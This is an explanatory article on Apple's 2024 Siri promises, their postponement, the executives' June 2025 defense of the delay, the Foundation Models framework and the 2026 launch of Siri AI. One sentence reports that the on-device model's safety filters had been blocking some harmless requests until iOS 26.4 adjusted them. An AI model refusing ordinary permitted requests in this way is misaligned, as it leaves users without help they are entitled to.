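# Apple's AI announcements at WWDC 2025 and its executives' defense of the Siri delay

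## The Siri that Apple promised in 2024 and postponed in 2025

Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple introduced it in 2011 to handle spoken requests such as setting an alarm, calling a relative or giving tomorrow's weather. In June 2024 the company presented a far more capable version, which would search a person's own messages and mail, work with what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. Apple postponed that version in March 2025. In interviews three months later, two senior executives, Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak, explained the delay and insisted that the software shown in 2024 was real. Critics disputed their account and customers sued. Apple introduced a replacement, Siri AI, on June 8, 2026 (Apple, 2026).

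At the time of the interviews, Federighi was Apple's senior vice president of software engineering, and Joswiak, whom colleagues call Joz, was senior vice president of worldwide marketing. Both regularly appeared at the Worldwide Developers Conference (WWDC), where Apple previews the year's software each June. Apple releases that software in the autumn and adds to it in smaller updates until the next year's release. So a feature announced in June 2024 for iOS 18, that year's iPhone operating system, could arrive as late as the following spring and still be on time.

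The new Siri was part of Apple Intelligence, a set of features that use generative models, the kind of AI that writes text or produces images on request. Apple (2024) announced the features in the press release *Introducing Apple Intelligence*. They could rewrite a user's emails, summarize notifications, and draw custom emoji. They were free, but the only iPhones that could run them were the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, so owners of other models would have to buy a new phone. Apple promised the first features that autumn, in U.S. English, and more over the next year.

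### The question about the flight

Kelsey Peterson presented Siri's part of the keynote. Cult of Mac's *AI-powered Siri is the new face of Apple Intelligence* (2024) identifies her as director of machine learning and AI. According to Apple's transcript, she began with modest improvements. She asked about the weather at Muir Beach, corrected herself to Muir Woods, and Siri handled the correction. She then asked for a hike "there" the next morning without naming the place again. She also typed a request for an alarm and asked how to write a message now and send it tomorrow. Peterson told the audience that all of this would be available as soon as they started using Apple Intelligence.

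The remaining three features, which together make up the "personalized Siri", were to come "over the course of the next year". Apple later postponed them.

Onscreen awareness would let Siri use whatever was on the display. If a friend texted a new address, the user could say "Add this address to his contact card," and Siri would work out which address and whose card.

In-app actions would let Siri carry out tasks inside apps. Peterson described a user asking Siri to find the photos of Stacey in New York in her pink coat, then to make one of them "pop", and then to add it to the note with Stacey's bio, which would take Siri from the Photos app to the Notes app. Siri could also act in other companies' apps, and Peterson's examples included a camera app and an email app.

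Personal context would let Siri look things up in the user's own data. It would find a friend's book recommendations when the user had forgotten whether they came by email, text or shared note. It would also find a photo of a driver's license, extract the number and type it into a form.

Peterson finished with a demonstration of personal context and actions working together. She was planning to pick her mother up from the airport, and she asked Siri when the flight would land. She explained that Siri had taken the flight details from an email her mother had sent and checked them against real-time flight tracking. She then asked about their lunch plan, a restaurant reservation her mother had mentioned only in a text. Finally, she asked how long it would take to get to the restaurant from the airport. Peterson had not opened Mail, Messages or Maps, and she thought the task would otherwise have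 taken minutes and probably a call to her mother.

David Pogue (2026) recalled in *Today, Apple Fixed Siri* that fans "lost their minds" over the demonstration and that investors added $200 billion to Apple's market value.

### What Siri would need in order to answer

In *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), John Gruber, who has long written about Apple on the blog Daring Fireball, explained why the flight question is harder for Siri than for a person. Siri could already identify "Mom", since it had long been able to phone relatives by such names. But it would have to search the user's mail for her current flight and not pick one from 2019 or last December. Then it would have to look up that flight's status and be right every time, because a user who is told 4:30 when the plane lands at 1:30 will arrive three hours late.

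Apple described the system for handling such requests in the keynote and, for programmers, in its *Platforms State of the Union* session at the same conference. The system has four main parts.

One is the semantic index, an on-device catalog of photos, messages, files, calendar events and other items, which lets software find things by meaning as well as by exact words. An email with flight details may contain an airline code and two times but not the word "landing", so a plain word search could easily miss it. The system uses the index to pick out the relevant items and passes them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer without any prior information about the user's mother, as long as it receives the right email and reads it correctly.

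That model runs on the phone where possible. To make it fit, Apple's engineers compressed its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) from 16 bits each to an average of less than 4. They also gave it adapters, small sets of additional parameters that the phone loads for one job, such as summarizing or proofreading, and swaps out for the next. An on-device model responds quickly and keeps personal data on the phone, but it has to be small, and Apple acknowledged that some features needed larger models to reason over more complex data.

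Apple built Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that run on Apple's own chips, for requests that the phone determines it can't handle alone. The phone encrypts the data relevant to the task and sends it to a group of servers that can decrypt it. The servers keep none of the data after they reply, and Apple has no access to it. The phone connects only to servers running software that Apple has publicly logged, so that outside researchers can inspect it.

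The last part, App Intents, lets Siri take actions in apps as well as answer questions. Developers use this framework to declare what their apps can do, such as creating a draft or opening a note. Siri then matches the user's words to one of those actions and triggers it.

Peterson's errand would work roughly as follows. The phone determines whether its own model can handle the request. The index finds the mother's email, the model extracts the flight, and Siri checks it with a tracking service. For lunch, the index finds the text message. For the drive, Siri has to interpret "there" as the restaurant and get a travel time from Maps. Each step depends on the one before, so finding the wrong email at the start would make all the later results wrong.

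The three features were not equally hard. Nick Heer argued in *Rotten in Cupertino*, on his blog Pixel Envy, that the simplest kind of personal context was feasible because Spotlight, the iPhone's search tool, already indexed much of the data. When he searched his phone for his barber's shop, he could see his past appointments, but when he asked Siri, it found none. He considered onscreen awareness and in-app actions far more ambitious, and in-app actions also depended on work by other companies. That work had barely begun in June 2024, when Apple had definitions ready for two categories of app actions, with more to come later in the year, and said that Siri would learn to use them "over time".

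### From the iPhone 16 to the postponement

Apple repeated the promise when it unveiled the iPhone 16 line on September 9, 2024. The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the phones as the first smartphones "built from the ground up with Apple Intelligence". In its press release for the 16 Pro, Apple (2024) listed personal context, onscreen awareness and hundreds of new app actions among the features due "later this year and in the months following". Pogue is therefore mistaken in recalling that Apple never mentioned the new Siri again after the demonstration. Apple also advertised the new Siri.

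The first public sign of trouble came in February 2025, when Bloomberg reported that Apple was still racing to finish the software and that features planned for April might slip to May or later. On March 7, Apple spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy sent a statement to Reuters and Gruber. Heer noted in *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* that Apple did not post it on its own website. In the statement, Apple first listed what it had shipped: a more conversational Siri, typed requests, product knowledge and a link to ChatGPT. It then said that the personalized features would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to roll them out "in the coming year".

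That phrase could mean the remainder of 2025 or the twelve months to March 2026. Gruber argued that it meant the next release cycle, that of iOS 19 (which Apple later renamed iOS 26). Apple's years run from one WWDC to the next, he reasoned, and a release in the last updates to iOS 18 would still have met the original schedule, so Apple would have had no reason to announce a delay. Apple confirmed in June 2025 that the phrase meant 2026. Gruber was right that the features had missed the iOS 18 cycle, but he had also told readers they could "bank on" the next one, and the rebuilt Siri did not come until iOS 27.

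Apple hardly ever announces a delay, mainly because it hardly ever announces a product early. Gruber named a few precedents. The white iPhone 4 came ten months late, and the first AirPods came about two months late. Apple announced the AirPower charging mat in 2017 and cancelled it 18 months later. When Apple delayed the new Siri in March 2025, readers had some reason to wonder whether it would arrive late or never. Within days, Apple also withdrew a video advertisement for it. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025) relayed a Bloomberg report that executives had called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing" in a meeting with worried staff.

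That month Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, took Siri away from John Giannandrea, the company's head of AI and a former Google executive. He gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led the development of the Vision Pro headset and would now report to Federighi. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on March 20, in a story that Daring Fireball (2025) quoted, that Cook had lost confidence in Giannandrea's ability to "execute on product development". Giannandrea stayed on and, according to Fortune, still ran most of Apple's AI work, though he would soon lose robotics too.

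The change and the delay announced two weeks earlier probably both resulted from troubles that Apple's management had known about for some time, rather than the change being punishment for the delay. The Decoder's *Apple shifts Siri development to Vision Pro chief in major AI restructuring* cites a Bloomberg report that the change had been "months in the making". It made Federighi newly responsible for Siri when he answered for the delay in the June interviews, though he had presented Apple Intelligence himself in 2024.

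### The interviews of June 2025

At WWDC 2025, which opened on June 9, Apple announced a new visual design, live translation and other, smaller AI features. It "only glancingly acknowledged" the previous year's promises (Michigan Public, 2025). Its executives explained the Siri delay at greater length in interviews.

Shortly after the keynote, Mark Spoonauer of Tom's Guide and Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar interviewed Federighi and Joswiak together, then wrote separate accounts. As an example of what was missing, Federighi described asking Siri for a podcast that Joswiak had sent, which Siri would find in messages or email and perhaps act on. "That piece is the piece that we have not delivered, yet," he said, as quoted in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence* (Ulanoff, 2025). *Apple WWDC Interview* (Spoonauer, 2025) listed all three features as undelivered.

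In the best-known interview, Joanna Stern, then the Wall Street Journal's personal technology columnist, spoke to both men on June 10, the day after the keynote. The Journal released a seven-minute cut that day and the full 24 minutes on June 13 as *Apple Execs on What Went Wrong With Siri, iOS 26 and More* (2025). Stern first asked about the smarter Siri promised the year before ("Where is she?"), and AI took up the first half of the conversation. Federighi also spoke, without Joswiak, to the YouTube presenter Justine Ezarik. Heer listed the interviews in Pixel Envy's *Apple Insists It Had a Working Version of Personalized Siri Features* and noticed how carefully Apple repeated across them that a first version had worked, though not reliably enough to ship, and that it would commit to no date more precise than 2026.

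Apple executives appeared every year from 2015 to 2024 on the live WWDC edition of Gruber's podcast, *The Talk Show*, beginning with the marketing chief Phil Schiller. The guests in 2024 were Federighi, Joswiak and Giannandrea. In March 2025, Gruber published an essay accusing Apple of having "pitched a story that wasn't true". On May 29, Gruber (2025) told his readers that Apple had declined his invitation "for the first time since 2015" and that he was "invigorated by this".

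Gruber's notice gave no reason for the refusal. M.G. Siegler, quoted in Michael Tsai's *The Talk Show Live, Without Apple* (2025), saw two possibilities: Apple wanted to avoid unstaged questions, or it was freezing Gruber out. The first is hard to reconcile with Stern's interview, unless Apple objected to an unedited conversation before a theater audience. The second fits what Gruber said afterwards in an interview summarized in MacRumors' *John Gruber Reacts to Apple Declining His Interview After His Criticism* (2025). He said that Apple was "not happy" with the essay and thought it unfair. This is only Gruber's account, and it doesn't show that the essay caused the refusal. He called Apple's absence "a total win for me" and a huge loss for the company, because it demonstrated his independence. Tsai doubted that listeners had lost much, since the executives used to dodge most of the interesting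 questions.

On June 10, Gruber hosted Nilay Patel, the editor of The Verge, and Stern, whose short interview with Federighi and Joswiak had come out that day, on stage. According to Cassinelli (2026), he had the same two guests on *The Talk Show* in June 2026.

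## What Apple announced at WWDC 2025 and why it offered no chatbot

Near the start of the keynote on June 9, 2025, Craig Federighi reviewed the Apple Intelligence features already available and then turned to the delayed Siri features. He said in Apple's *Keynote* (2025) that Apple was still building them because they had "needed more time to reach our high quality bar", and he promised to share more in the coming year. The remark took two sentences of a 92-minute video. He then moved on to new languages, better models and Liquid Glass, a translucent look that Apple called its broadest design update ever. Apple also began numbering its operating systems by year, so the successor to iOS 18 became iOS 26.

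### The new features

Live Translation works in Messages, FaceTime and Phone. In Messages, it translates what the user types into the recipient's language and translates replies as they arrive. On FaceTime calls, it shows translated captions while the user hears the other person's voice. On phone calls, it speaks the translation aloud. Apple's own models run on the device, so conversations don't have to go to a server. In its press release, Apple (2025) listed nine launch languages for Messages: English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Brazilian Portuguese, Spanish and simplified Chinese. Calls had to be one-on-one and supported only five languages (English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish).

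Apple extended visual intelligence, which already let people point the camera at an object and ask about it, to the phone's screen. After pressing the buttons that take a screenshot, the user can ask ChatGPT about the screen or highlight an object, such as a lamp, and search Google or Etsy for similar ones. If the screen shows an event, the phone offers to add it to the calendar and fills in the date, time and place.

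Shortcuts, an app for chaining actions into small automations, gained steps that pass text to one of Apple's models or to ChatGPT. In Apple's example, a student uses a model to compare a lecture transcript with their notes and add any missing key points. Workout Buddy, on the Apple Watch, uses heart rate, pace and past workouts to generate encouragement, spoken in a synthetic voice that Apple made from recordings of the trainers in its Fitness+ videos. ChatGPT also supplied new styles for Image Playground, Apple's image generator, and could help programmers write code in Xcode, Apple's development tool.

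Some of the new features overlapped with the Siri features Apple had postponed. Visual intelligence could read an event off the screen, and the Wallet app could find order details in emails from shops. Onscreen awareness and personal context were supposed to do the same for whatever the user asked. Apple chose the tasks for the 2025 features in advance, which made them much easier to test. Apple's technical report on its models, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes how the company tested the calendar feature. It collected flyers in a range of settings and camera angles and measured how accurately the model extracted the date and location. It's hard to see how anyone could collect a comparable set for every question a person might ask Siri.

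The reception was subdued. Angelo Zino, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, called the event a "dud", which Fortune (2025) linked to the absence of the bold promises of recent years. *WWDC 2025 Keynote* (Tsai, 2025) collected reactions from developers and writers. The app developer Marco Arment had expected a cheerful demonstration with no apology for Apple Intelligence, plus some good features mostly unrelated to AI, and wrote that this was "exactly what we got". Joe Rosensteel remained dissatisfied with Apple and complained of a lack of new ideas. John Gruber was more approving and thought Apple had learned from the year before. As far as he could tell, Apple could demonstrate every major feature to reporters and had already put it in the test versions for developers. Executives told him that they planned to ship everything that fall.

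The warmest praise in Tsai's collection was for direct access to Apple's AI models, a feature most users would never see. Rui Carmo called it a "game-changer for app developers", though he also thought Apple should have offered it from the beginning.

### A language model for other companies' apps

Apple provides that access through the Foundation Models framework, a programming interface that lets any app use the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence. Before, developers who wanted a language model usually had to send the user's text to a server and pay for each request. Requests to Apple's model are free, work offline and keep the text on the device. The model is part of the operating system, so using it doesn't make the app bigger.

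The model has about 3 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they would take up 6 gigabytes, far too much for a phone that also has to run apps. Apple stores most of them in 2 bits each, which would reduce the total to about 0.75 gigabytes. The loaded model takes up more because some parts use more bits and it needs working space. Its memory use is about 1.2 gigabytes, according to *iOS 26*, developer Gubarenko's notes from a question session on the framework.

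Two bits can represent only four values, so the compression rounds parameters very coarsely. Apple's engineers compensate by simulating this rounding during training. Each time the training software uses a parameter, it first replaces it with the nearest of four values: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, multiplied by a scale that training also adjusts. If the scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.07 becomes 0.05. The model therefore learns parameters that still work after rounding. Apple then trains small adapters to recover some of the accuracy that is still lost. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the model scored 67.8 before compression and 64.4 after it, which seems a modest loss for a model one-eighth the size.

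Language models write prose by default, and apps need data. A developer can ask for a particular format in the prompt, but the model will sometimes get it wrong. Apple's answer is guided generation. The developer declares the kind of data the app needs, and the framework makes the model produce exactly that. Suppose an app should turn a note into a shopping list, and the note reads "Party Saturday. Six lemons, two bags of ice, ask Priya about chairs." The code, modeled on the samples in Apple's *Meet the Foundation Models framework* (2025), could look like this:

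```swift
@Generable
struct Item {
    var name: String
    var quantity: Int
}

@Generable
struct ShoppingList {
    @Guide(description: "Things to buy")
    var items: [Item]
}

let session = LanguageModelSession()
let response = try await session.respond(
    to: "Make a shopping list from this note: \(note)",
    generating: ShoppingList.self
)
```

The first two blocks declare that a shopping list consists of items, each with a name (text) and a quantity (a whole number). The last block sends the note to the model. If all goes well, the app gets back two items, lemons with quantity 6 and bags of ice with quantity 2, and can show each with its own checkbox.

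A language model writes one token (three or four characters of English) at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Guided generation uses a technique called constrained decoding, which rules out tokens that would break the declared format. When the model reaches the quantity, it can write "6" but not "half a dozen". The output therefore always has the right format, but its content may still be wrong, since nothing in the code would stop the model from adding one chair to the list.

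The to-do app Stuff does something similar. When a user types "Call Sophia Friday", it puts the date and the task in the right fields.

Tool calling lets the model use code that the developer has written. The shopping app, for example, might have a function that looks up what is already in the kitchen. The developer gives the function a name and a short description, which the framework passes to the model along with the request. If the model calls the function to look up "lemons", the framework runs it and adds the result to the session's transcript. The model can then use the result in its answer. Guided generation applies to these calls too, so the model can't call a function that doesn't exist, but it can still choose the wrong one or look up the wrong thing.

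Apple told developers that the model suits tasks such as summarizing, extracting and classifying text, but lacks the world knowledge and advanced reasoning of large server models. It advised them to break bigger tasks into pieces. According to Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for developers, a session can hold 4,096 tokens, or about 2,000 to 3,000 English words. The instructions, the user's text, the declared format, the tool descriptions and the model's answers all count toward that total. When a session exceeds the limit, the framework returns an error, and the app has to start a new session and carry over a summary or a few of the earlier entries. An app therefore has to summarize a long article in sections and then combine the results. Apple also recommends giving the model no more than three to five tools.

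### Was the server model "GPT-4o class"?

For larger jobs, Apple Intelligence uses a second model, which runs on Private Cloud Compute. In the interview for The Wall Street Journal, Stern asked Federighi whether Apple wanted its own models to have the capabilities of OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Federighi replied that they already did, said Apple had just published a paper on them, and called the server model "GPT-4o class in many regards". OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024.

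Apple's own publications don't support him very well. In a research post dated June 9, with figures that it revised in July, Apple (2025) reported that human graders had compared answers from the server model with answers from others. Apple's model did well against Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta of about the same size, but it was "behind" GPT-4o. On questions about images it was behind both. The Decoder read the text results as showing that Apple's models "lag well behind" GPT-4o. The technical report of July 2025 adds scores on three standard tests:

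| Test | Apple's server model | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 80.2 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 74.6 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics, several languages) | 87.1 | 90.3 | 90.3 |

Near the top of a scale, it makes more sense to compare errors than the small gaps between scores. Apple's model got about a third more answers wrong than GPT-4o in mathematics, almost 40 percent more on MMLU and almost 60 percent more on the multilingual version. These scores also appear to belong to the model before compression, which lowered its MMLU score by about another point.

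Federighi's "in many regards" is too vague for any table to refute, since he didn't say which regards he meant. The mathematics score is at least close to GPT-4o's. But "GPT-4o class" was too generous as a general description of Apple's model in June 2025, and GPT-4o was already a year old.

In 2026, Apple replaced the server model with one it built with Google. Apple's graders preferred the new model's answers on 64.7 percent of prompts and the 2025 model's on 8.7 percent, and had no preference on the rest.

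### The features and the framework since 2025

iOS 26 came out in September 2025 with Live Translation and the other main features, so Apple kept the promise that its executives had made to Gruber. At the end of that month, Apple (2025) described about twenty apps that already used the framework. Most of them gave the model the kind of small job it was meant for. The biology app CellWalk, for example, explains unfamiliar terms and uses tool calling to base the explanations on its own scientific data. Apple picked these apps to advertise the framework, so they are evidence that developers could build with it quickly, but they don't tell us how many users cared.

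The model's small context window remained a nuisance for developers. In March 2026, iOS 26.4 let them count tokens before sending a request. InfoQ's *Apple Improves Context Window Management for its Foundation Models* (2026) compared working within the limit to managing memory on a computer with very little of it. iOS 26.4 also adjusted the safety filters, which had been blocking some harmless requests.

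Apple made much larger changes at WWDC 2026, for release with iOS 27 that September. Apple's *What's new in the Foundation Models framework* (2026) presented a rebuilt on-device model that handles images and is better at logic and tool calling. Apps also gained access to a model on Private Cloud Compute that can reason at length before answering and has a 32,000-token context window. A new search tool, one of developers' most frequent requests, lets a model search an index on the device.

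It isn't clear how much the on-device limit grew. Apple's sample code shows 8,192 tokens, but *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a discussion on Apple's developer site from the same month, still gives 4,096. The limit may depend on the device, since Apple advises developers to check it and adapt their apps to the hardware.

Developers can now use the same framework code with Claude, Gemini or almost any other language model, as well as Apple's own, and Apple announced that it would release the core of the framework as open source. A developer who switches an app to an outside company's server will usually have to pay that company, and the app will lose the offline use that Apple had stressed in 2025. Apple's own cloud model is free only for developers who belong to the App Store Small Business Program and have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads, according to Apple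 (2026).

Relying on a model that comes with the operating system has a drawback. When a user installs iOS 27, the new model replaces the old one in every app, so Apple told developers to test their prompts again.

### The argument over chatbots

Apple announced no chatbot of its own at WWDC 2025, and the two executives defended that choice at some length. Stern told them she didn't use Apple Intelligence much but used competitors' products a lot, and asked whether Apple could keep up. Greg Joswiak answered that Apple had a different strategy, which was to improve existing features with generative AI, sometimes so quietly that people wouldn't know they were using it. "There's no destination, there's no app called Apple Intelligence," he said. People who wanted a chatbot could use ChatGPT through Apple's software, and Apple had picked ChatGPT because it thought it was the best.

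Federighi compared AI with the internet. When people began to shop on Amazon, search the web and watch cat videos, he argued, nobody asked why Apple didn't have its own version of each. The internet was big enough for many companies, and Apple benefited by making it easy to use on its devices. He likewise saw no problem if people used Siri for some tasks and another company's AI for others.

The comparison works well enough for Amazon, which didn't compete with anything central to Apple's products, but less well for an assistant, because Apple already had its own. A person who asks ChatGPT a question instead of Siri is replacing part of the iPhone. When Stern said that people expected Siri to be at least as good as the competition, Federighi agreed that it ultimately should be. Apple later shifted its own position and gave Siri a dedicated app in 2026.

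Tsai, in *Apple’s Spin on AI and iPadOS Multitasking*, thought the executives were answering a complaint nobody had made. "I have never heard someone wish for an Apple chatbot," he wrote. He considered the strategy of building AI into existing features mostly sensible, but thought Apple was executing it badly because some features hadn't shipped on time and those that had were worse than similar features from other companies. He also disliked the suggestion that Stern might be using Apple Intelligence without noticing, since a technology columnist would obviously know.

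According to a reply that Tsai added to his post on June 17, ordinary users weren't asking for an Apple chatbot, but plenty of other people were. Venture capitalists, Wall Street and many technology commentators had decided that "AI means chatbots", and by that standard Apple was behind. If so, Federighi and Joswiak were answering a view that people actually held, and "straw man" is too strong. But they were still answering the easier criticism. Someone who accepts their whole case against a chatbot can still ask why the features they preferred were late or weak. Tsai gave no examples of the weak ones, but Apple's test results lend him some support, because a feature that depends on a language model is limited by how good the model is. Apple was also sending people to ChatGPT for questions about what was on their screens, a task close to the center of what it wanted Apple Intelligence to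 do.

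## Why the new Siri missed its quality bar, and what Apple shipped in 2026

Craig Federighi said the features were missing because Apple had built them on an architecture its engineers couldn't make reliable enough. An architecture here is the arrangement of indexes, models and app actions that turns a request into a result. Apple had planned two for the new Siri. V1 would come first, with what Federighi called "basic capabilities", and V2 would be the fuller system Apple ultimately wanted.

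### V1 and V2

Federighi said V1 was working in time for WWDC 2024 and could handle the requests in the keynote, though critics dispute this. He told Ulanoff that Apple had "high confidence" in it at the time and expected to release it by December 2024 or, failing that, in the spring.

After the conference, Apple's engineers spent months extending V1 to more App Intents and improving its search. Apple's staff also began using it, but it kept failing. Federighi told The Wall Street Journal that it failed "as you got off the beaten path", because people can ask Siri anything and everyone's phone holds different data. Kelsey Peterson's demonstration had covered only a handful of requests.

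In the spring of 2025, Apple concluded that more work on V1 wouldn't fix this. "We could push and push and push," Federighi said, but the result would still fall short of what customers expected. So Apple moved to V2.

When Ulanoff asked whether that meant rebuilding Siri entirely, Federighi said no. He said V1 was "sort of half of the V2 architecture", and that Apple was now extending it across all of Siri, which gave much higher quality. This implies that under V1 some requests would still have gone through Siri's older software, with the problems of deciding which system should handle each request. But Federighi didn't describe the division or say which limitation kept V1 from shipping.

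Joanna Stern asked why Apple, with more engineers and more cash than most companies, couldn't make the features work. Federighi answered that the technology was new and that, when it came to automating devices reliably, "no one's doing it really well right now". Greg Joswiak said that the error rate had been unacceptable and that shipping the features anyway would have disappointed customers more than the delay did. He stood by the decision to hold them back, saying, "I'd make it again."

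Neither man would name a new date. Federighi joked that he could demonstrate V2 but wasn't going to. He said Apple would announce a date when it was ready to give the software to testers.

### How often the features worked

The executives gave no error rate, but a figure had leaked from a staff meeting three months earlier. Robby Walker, then in charge of Siri, called the delay "ugly" and "embarrassing" and told employees that the features worked properly only "up to two-thirds to 80%" of the time, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025). He added that competitors might have launched the features "in this state or worse".

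Siri's success rate could fall in Walker's range even if each step of a request worked fairly well. Suppose a request requires Siri to find the right email, read the flight number in it and look up that flight. If each of these three steps succeeds 93 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole request succeeds about 80 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80). If each step succeeds 87 percent of the time, the request succeeds about 66 percent of the time.

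The same arithmetic suggests that the remaining improvement would be hard. For three steps to all succeed 99 percent of the time, each has to succeed about 99.7 percent of the time, so the engineers would have to cut failures at each step from 7 in 100 to about 1 in 300. Someone who makes several requests in a row, as Peterson did, is even less likely to have them all work. If each request works 80 percent of the time, three in a row will all work only about half the time.

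The per-step rates are hypothetical, and real failures aren't independent. Still, Walker's range is good evidence for the central part of Federighi's account, because Walker was talking to colleagues before the June interviews and described software that often worked but failed too often to release.

Walker's remarks fit less well with Federighi's account of the timing. Federighi told Stern that Apple had to announce the delay when it realized it would move to V2. But in its March statement, Apple mentioned no change of architecture and said only that the work was taking longer than expected. Walker told staff that the group could "make more progress to get those percentages up", which sounds more like a plan to keep improving the existing software. Perhaps he meant that V2 would raise them, or Apple may have given up on V1 somewhat later than Federighi suggested.

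### The case that management failed

Bloomberg's reporting that Tim Cook had lost confidence in John Giannandrea pointed to a different cause. On the eve of WWDC 2026, Bloomberg published a longer history, which *New report details Apple's AI shakeup* (Christoffel, 2026) described as an account of internal shakeups during Apple's "AI pivot". Jason Snell, a longtime Apple journalist, wrote that Apple had lost two years "by fumbling the Apple Intelligence roll-out" (Six Colors' *Siri AI keeps on improving*, 2026).

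Bad management and bad architecture can easily go together, and Federighi's own account includes at least one questionable management decision. He said Apple already knew in 2024 that it ultimately wanted V2. It announced features built on V1 anyway, he told Ulanoff, because "the world wanted a really complete picture" of Apple's plans for AI. That was a reason to describe Apple's direction, but a weak one for promising particular features within a year, before its own staff had spent months using V1.

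In the interviews, Federighi didn't say what tests had given Apple its high confidence, who had judged them sufficient, or how many months passed between the first signs of trouble and the decision to stop. In the part of Stern's interview about AI, neither Federighi nor Joswiak mentioned that Apple had replaced the head of Siri three months earlier. The explanation that "this is new technology" doesn't address how a company with Apple's resources organized the work.

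The management explanation seems to be the better account of why Apple made the promise, but it explains less of the wait that followed. Mike Rockwell took over Siri in March 2025, and customers got the new version 18 months later, so it evidently wasn't nearly finished when he started.

### From V2 to Siri AI

The schedule slipped again in early 2026, though this time Apple had publicly promised nothing more precise than the year. On February 11, reports appeared that features Apple had expected to include in iOS 26.4 in March would probably move to iOS 26.5 in May and iOS 27 in September (PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors on Siri AI*). Customers ultimately had to wait for iOS 27. V2 had been "working in-house" the previous June, so it again took Apple more than a year to turn a working version into a reliable one.

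Apple announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, and let developers test it on most of its devices the same day. This mostly followed the rule Federighi had set in 2025, although Apple said only that the public release would come "later this year."

The new Siri runs on models that Apple built with Google. MacStories' *Siri AI and the Latest in Apple Intelligence* describes a new architecture developed in collaboration with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, with versions for the device and for Private Cloud Compute. At a press session after the keynote, however, Federighi said that Apple uses none of the Gemini app's code, none of the models that Google offers its own customers and none of the infrastructure that serves them (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). Siri AI doesn't use Google Search either.

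The Google agreement complicates Apple's 2025 explanation for the delay. Federighi blamed V1's architecture at the time and praised Apple's models, but Apple replaced those models within a year. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, had suspected the models from the start. When he read Walker's figures, he guessed that small models running on a phone were much harder to make reliable.

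Weak models were probably part of the problem, though Federighi left them out of his explanation. Andrew Cunningham's review for Ars Technica, excerpted in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026), lends this some support. Cunningham found that Siri on the Mac relies mainly on Apple's server model and that most requests fail without an internet connection. Some of those requests presumably need the web anyway. But if a better arrangement of the same small models had been enough, Apple would have had less reason to turn to Google.

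Rockwell described the work in much more drastic terms than Federighi had, saying at the same press session that Apple "tore" Siri "to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple likewise called Siri AI "entirely new" in its press release. A year earlier, Federighi had denied that V2 was a fresh start.

The two statements can both be true, because Federighi was comparing V2 with V1, which never shipped, while Rockwell was talking about Siri as a whole. Apple could replace all of the Siri that customers knew and still keep the half of V2 that it had already built. As in the 2024 design, Siri AI searches an index on the device, acts through a catalog of app actions and sends harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. The models are new, and Apple now describes a "system orchestrator" that draws on the index and the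 app actions to answer a request.

Both men also had reasons to slant their accounts as they did. In June 2025, a fresh start would have made V1 look like a dead end, while in June 2026 Apple was asking people to forget the old Siri. The plan itself may also have changed after Federighi spoke, when Apple adopted Google's models. In that case, Apple released V2 in outline, but not quite the system he had in-house.

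### Which features arrived, and for whom

Apple released Siri AI on September 14, 2026 (Apple, 2026), 27 months after Peterson's demonstration. It included all three postponed features, though one was incomplete.

Personal context came closest to the original promise. In 2025, Federighi's example of what Siri still couldn't find was a podcast that Joswiak had sent him. At WWDC 2026, Apple showed Siri finding and playing a podcast that someone had recommended in a message, as Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* reported. Rockwell asked Siri for a friend's address that he had never saved, and Siri found it in Messages and planned a trip there. Siri can also search other companies' apps if the developers add their apps' data to Spotlight's index.

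Apple's example of onscreen awareness was a user looking at a sports team's website and asking Siri to add all the upcoming home games to their calendar.

In-app actions worked in Apple's own apps, for tasks such as drafting an email or editing and sharing a set of photos. Support for other companies' apps was more limited. Apple said in the release notice that Tsai quoted that people could "continue" to text a friend in WhatsApp or play a book on Audible, which Siri could already do. It said new actions, such as drafting an email in Microsoft Outlook or searching for homework in the note-taking app Notability, would come "soon".

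Apple also added features it hadn't promised in 2024. Siri can answer general questions from the web, and a dedicated Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices. MacStories declared that Siri was officially a chatbot, a year after Federighi and Joswiak had argued against Apple making one.

Siri AI runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max and on every iPhone from the 16 on, so people who bought one of those phones for the promised Siri didn't need another. It also runs on iPads and Macs with an M1 chip or later, the latest iPad mini, the Vision Pro, and recent Apple Watches that are near a suitable iPhone. More expressive voices and better dictation require newer hardware, generally with at least 12 gigabytes of memory.

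A user's language and location matter more. At first Siri AI understood only English. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish followed on October 26, and Apple promised traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. Siri AI isn't available in China. Apple said in June that it was still working through regulatory requirements there.

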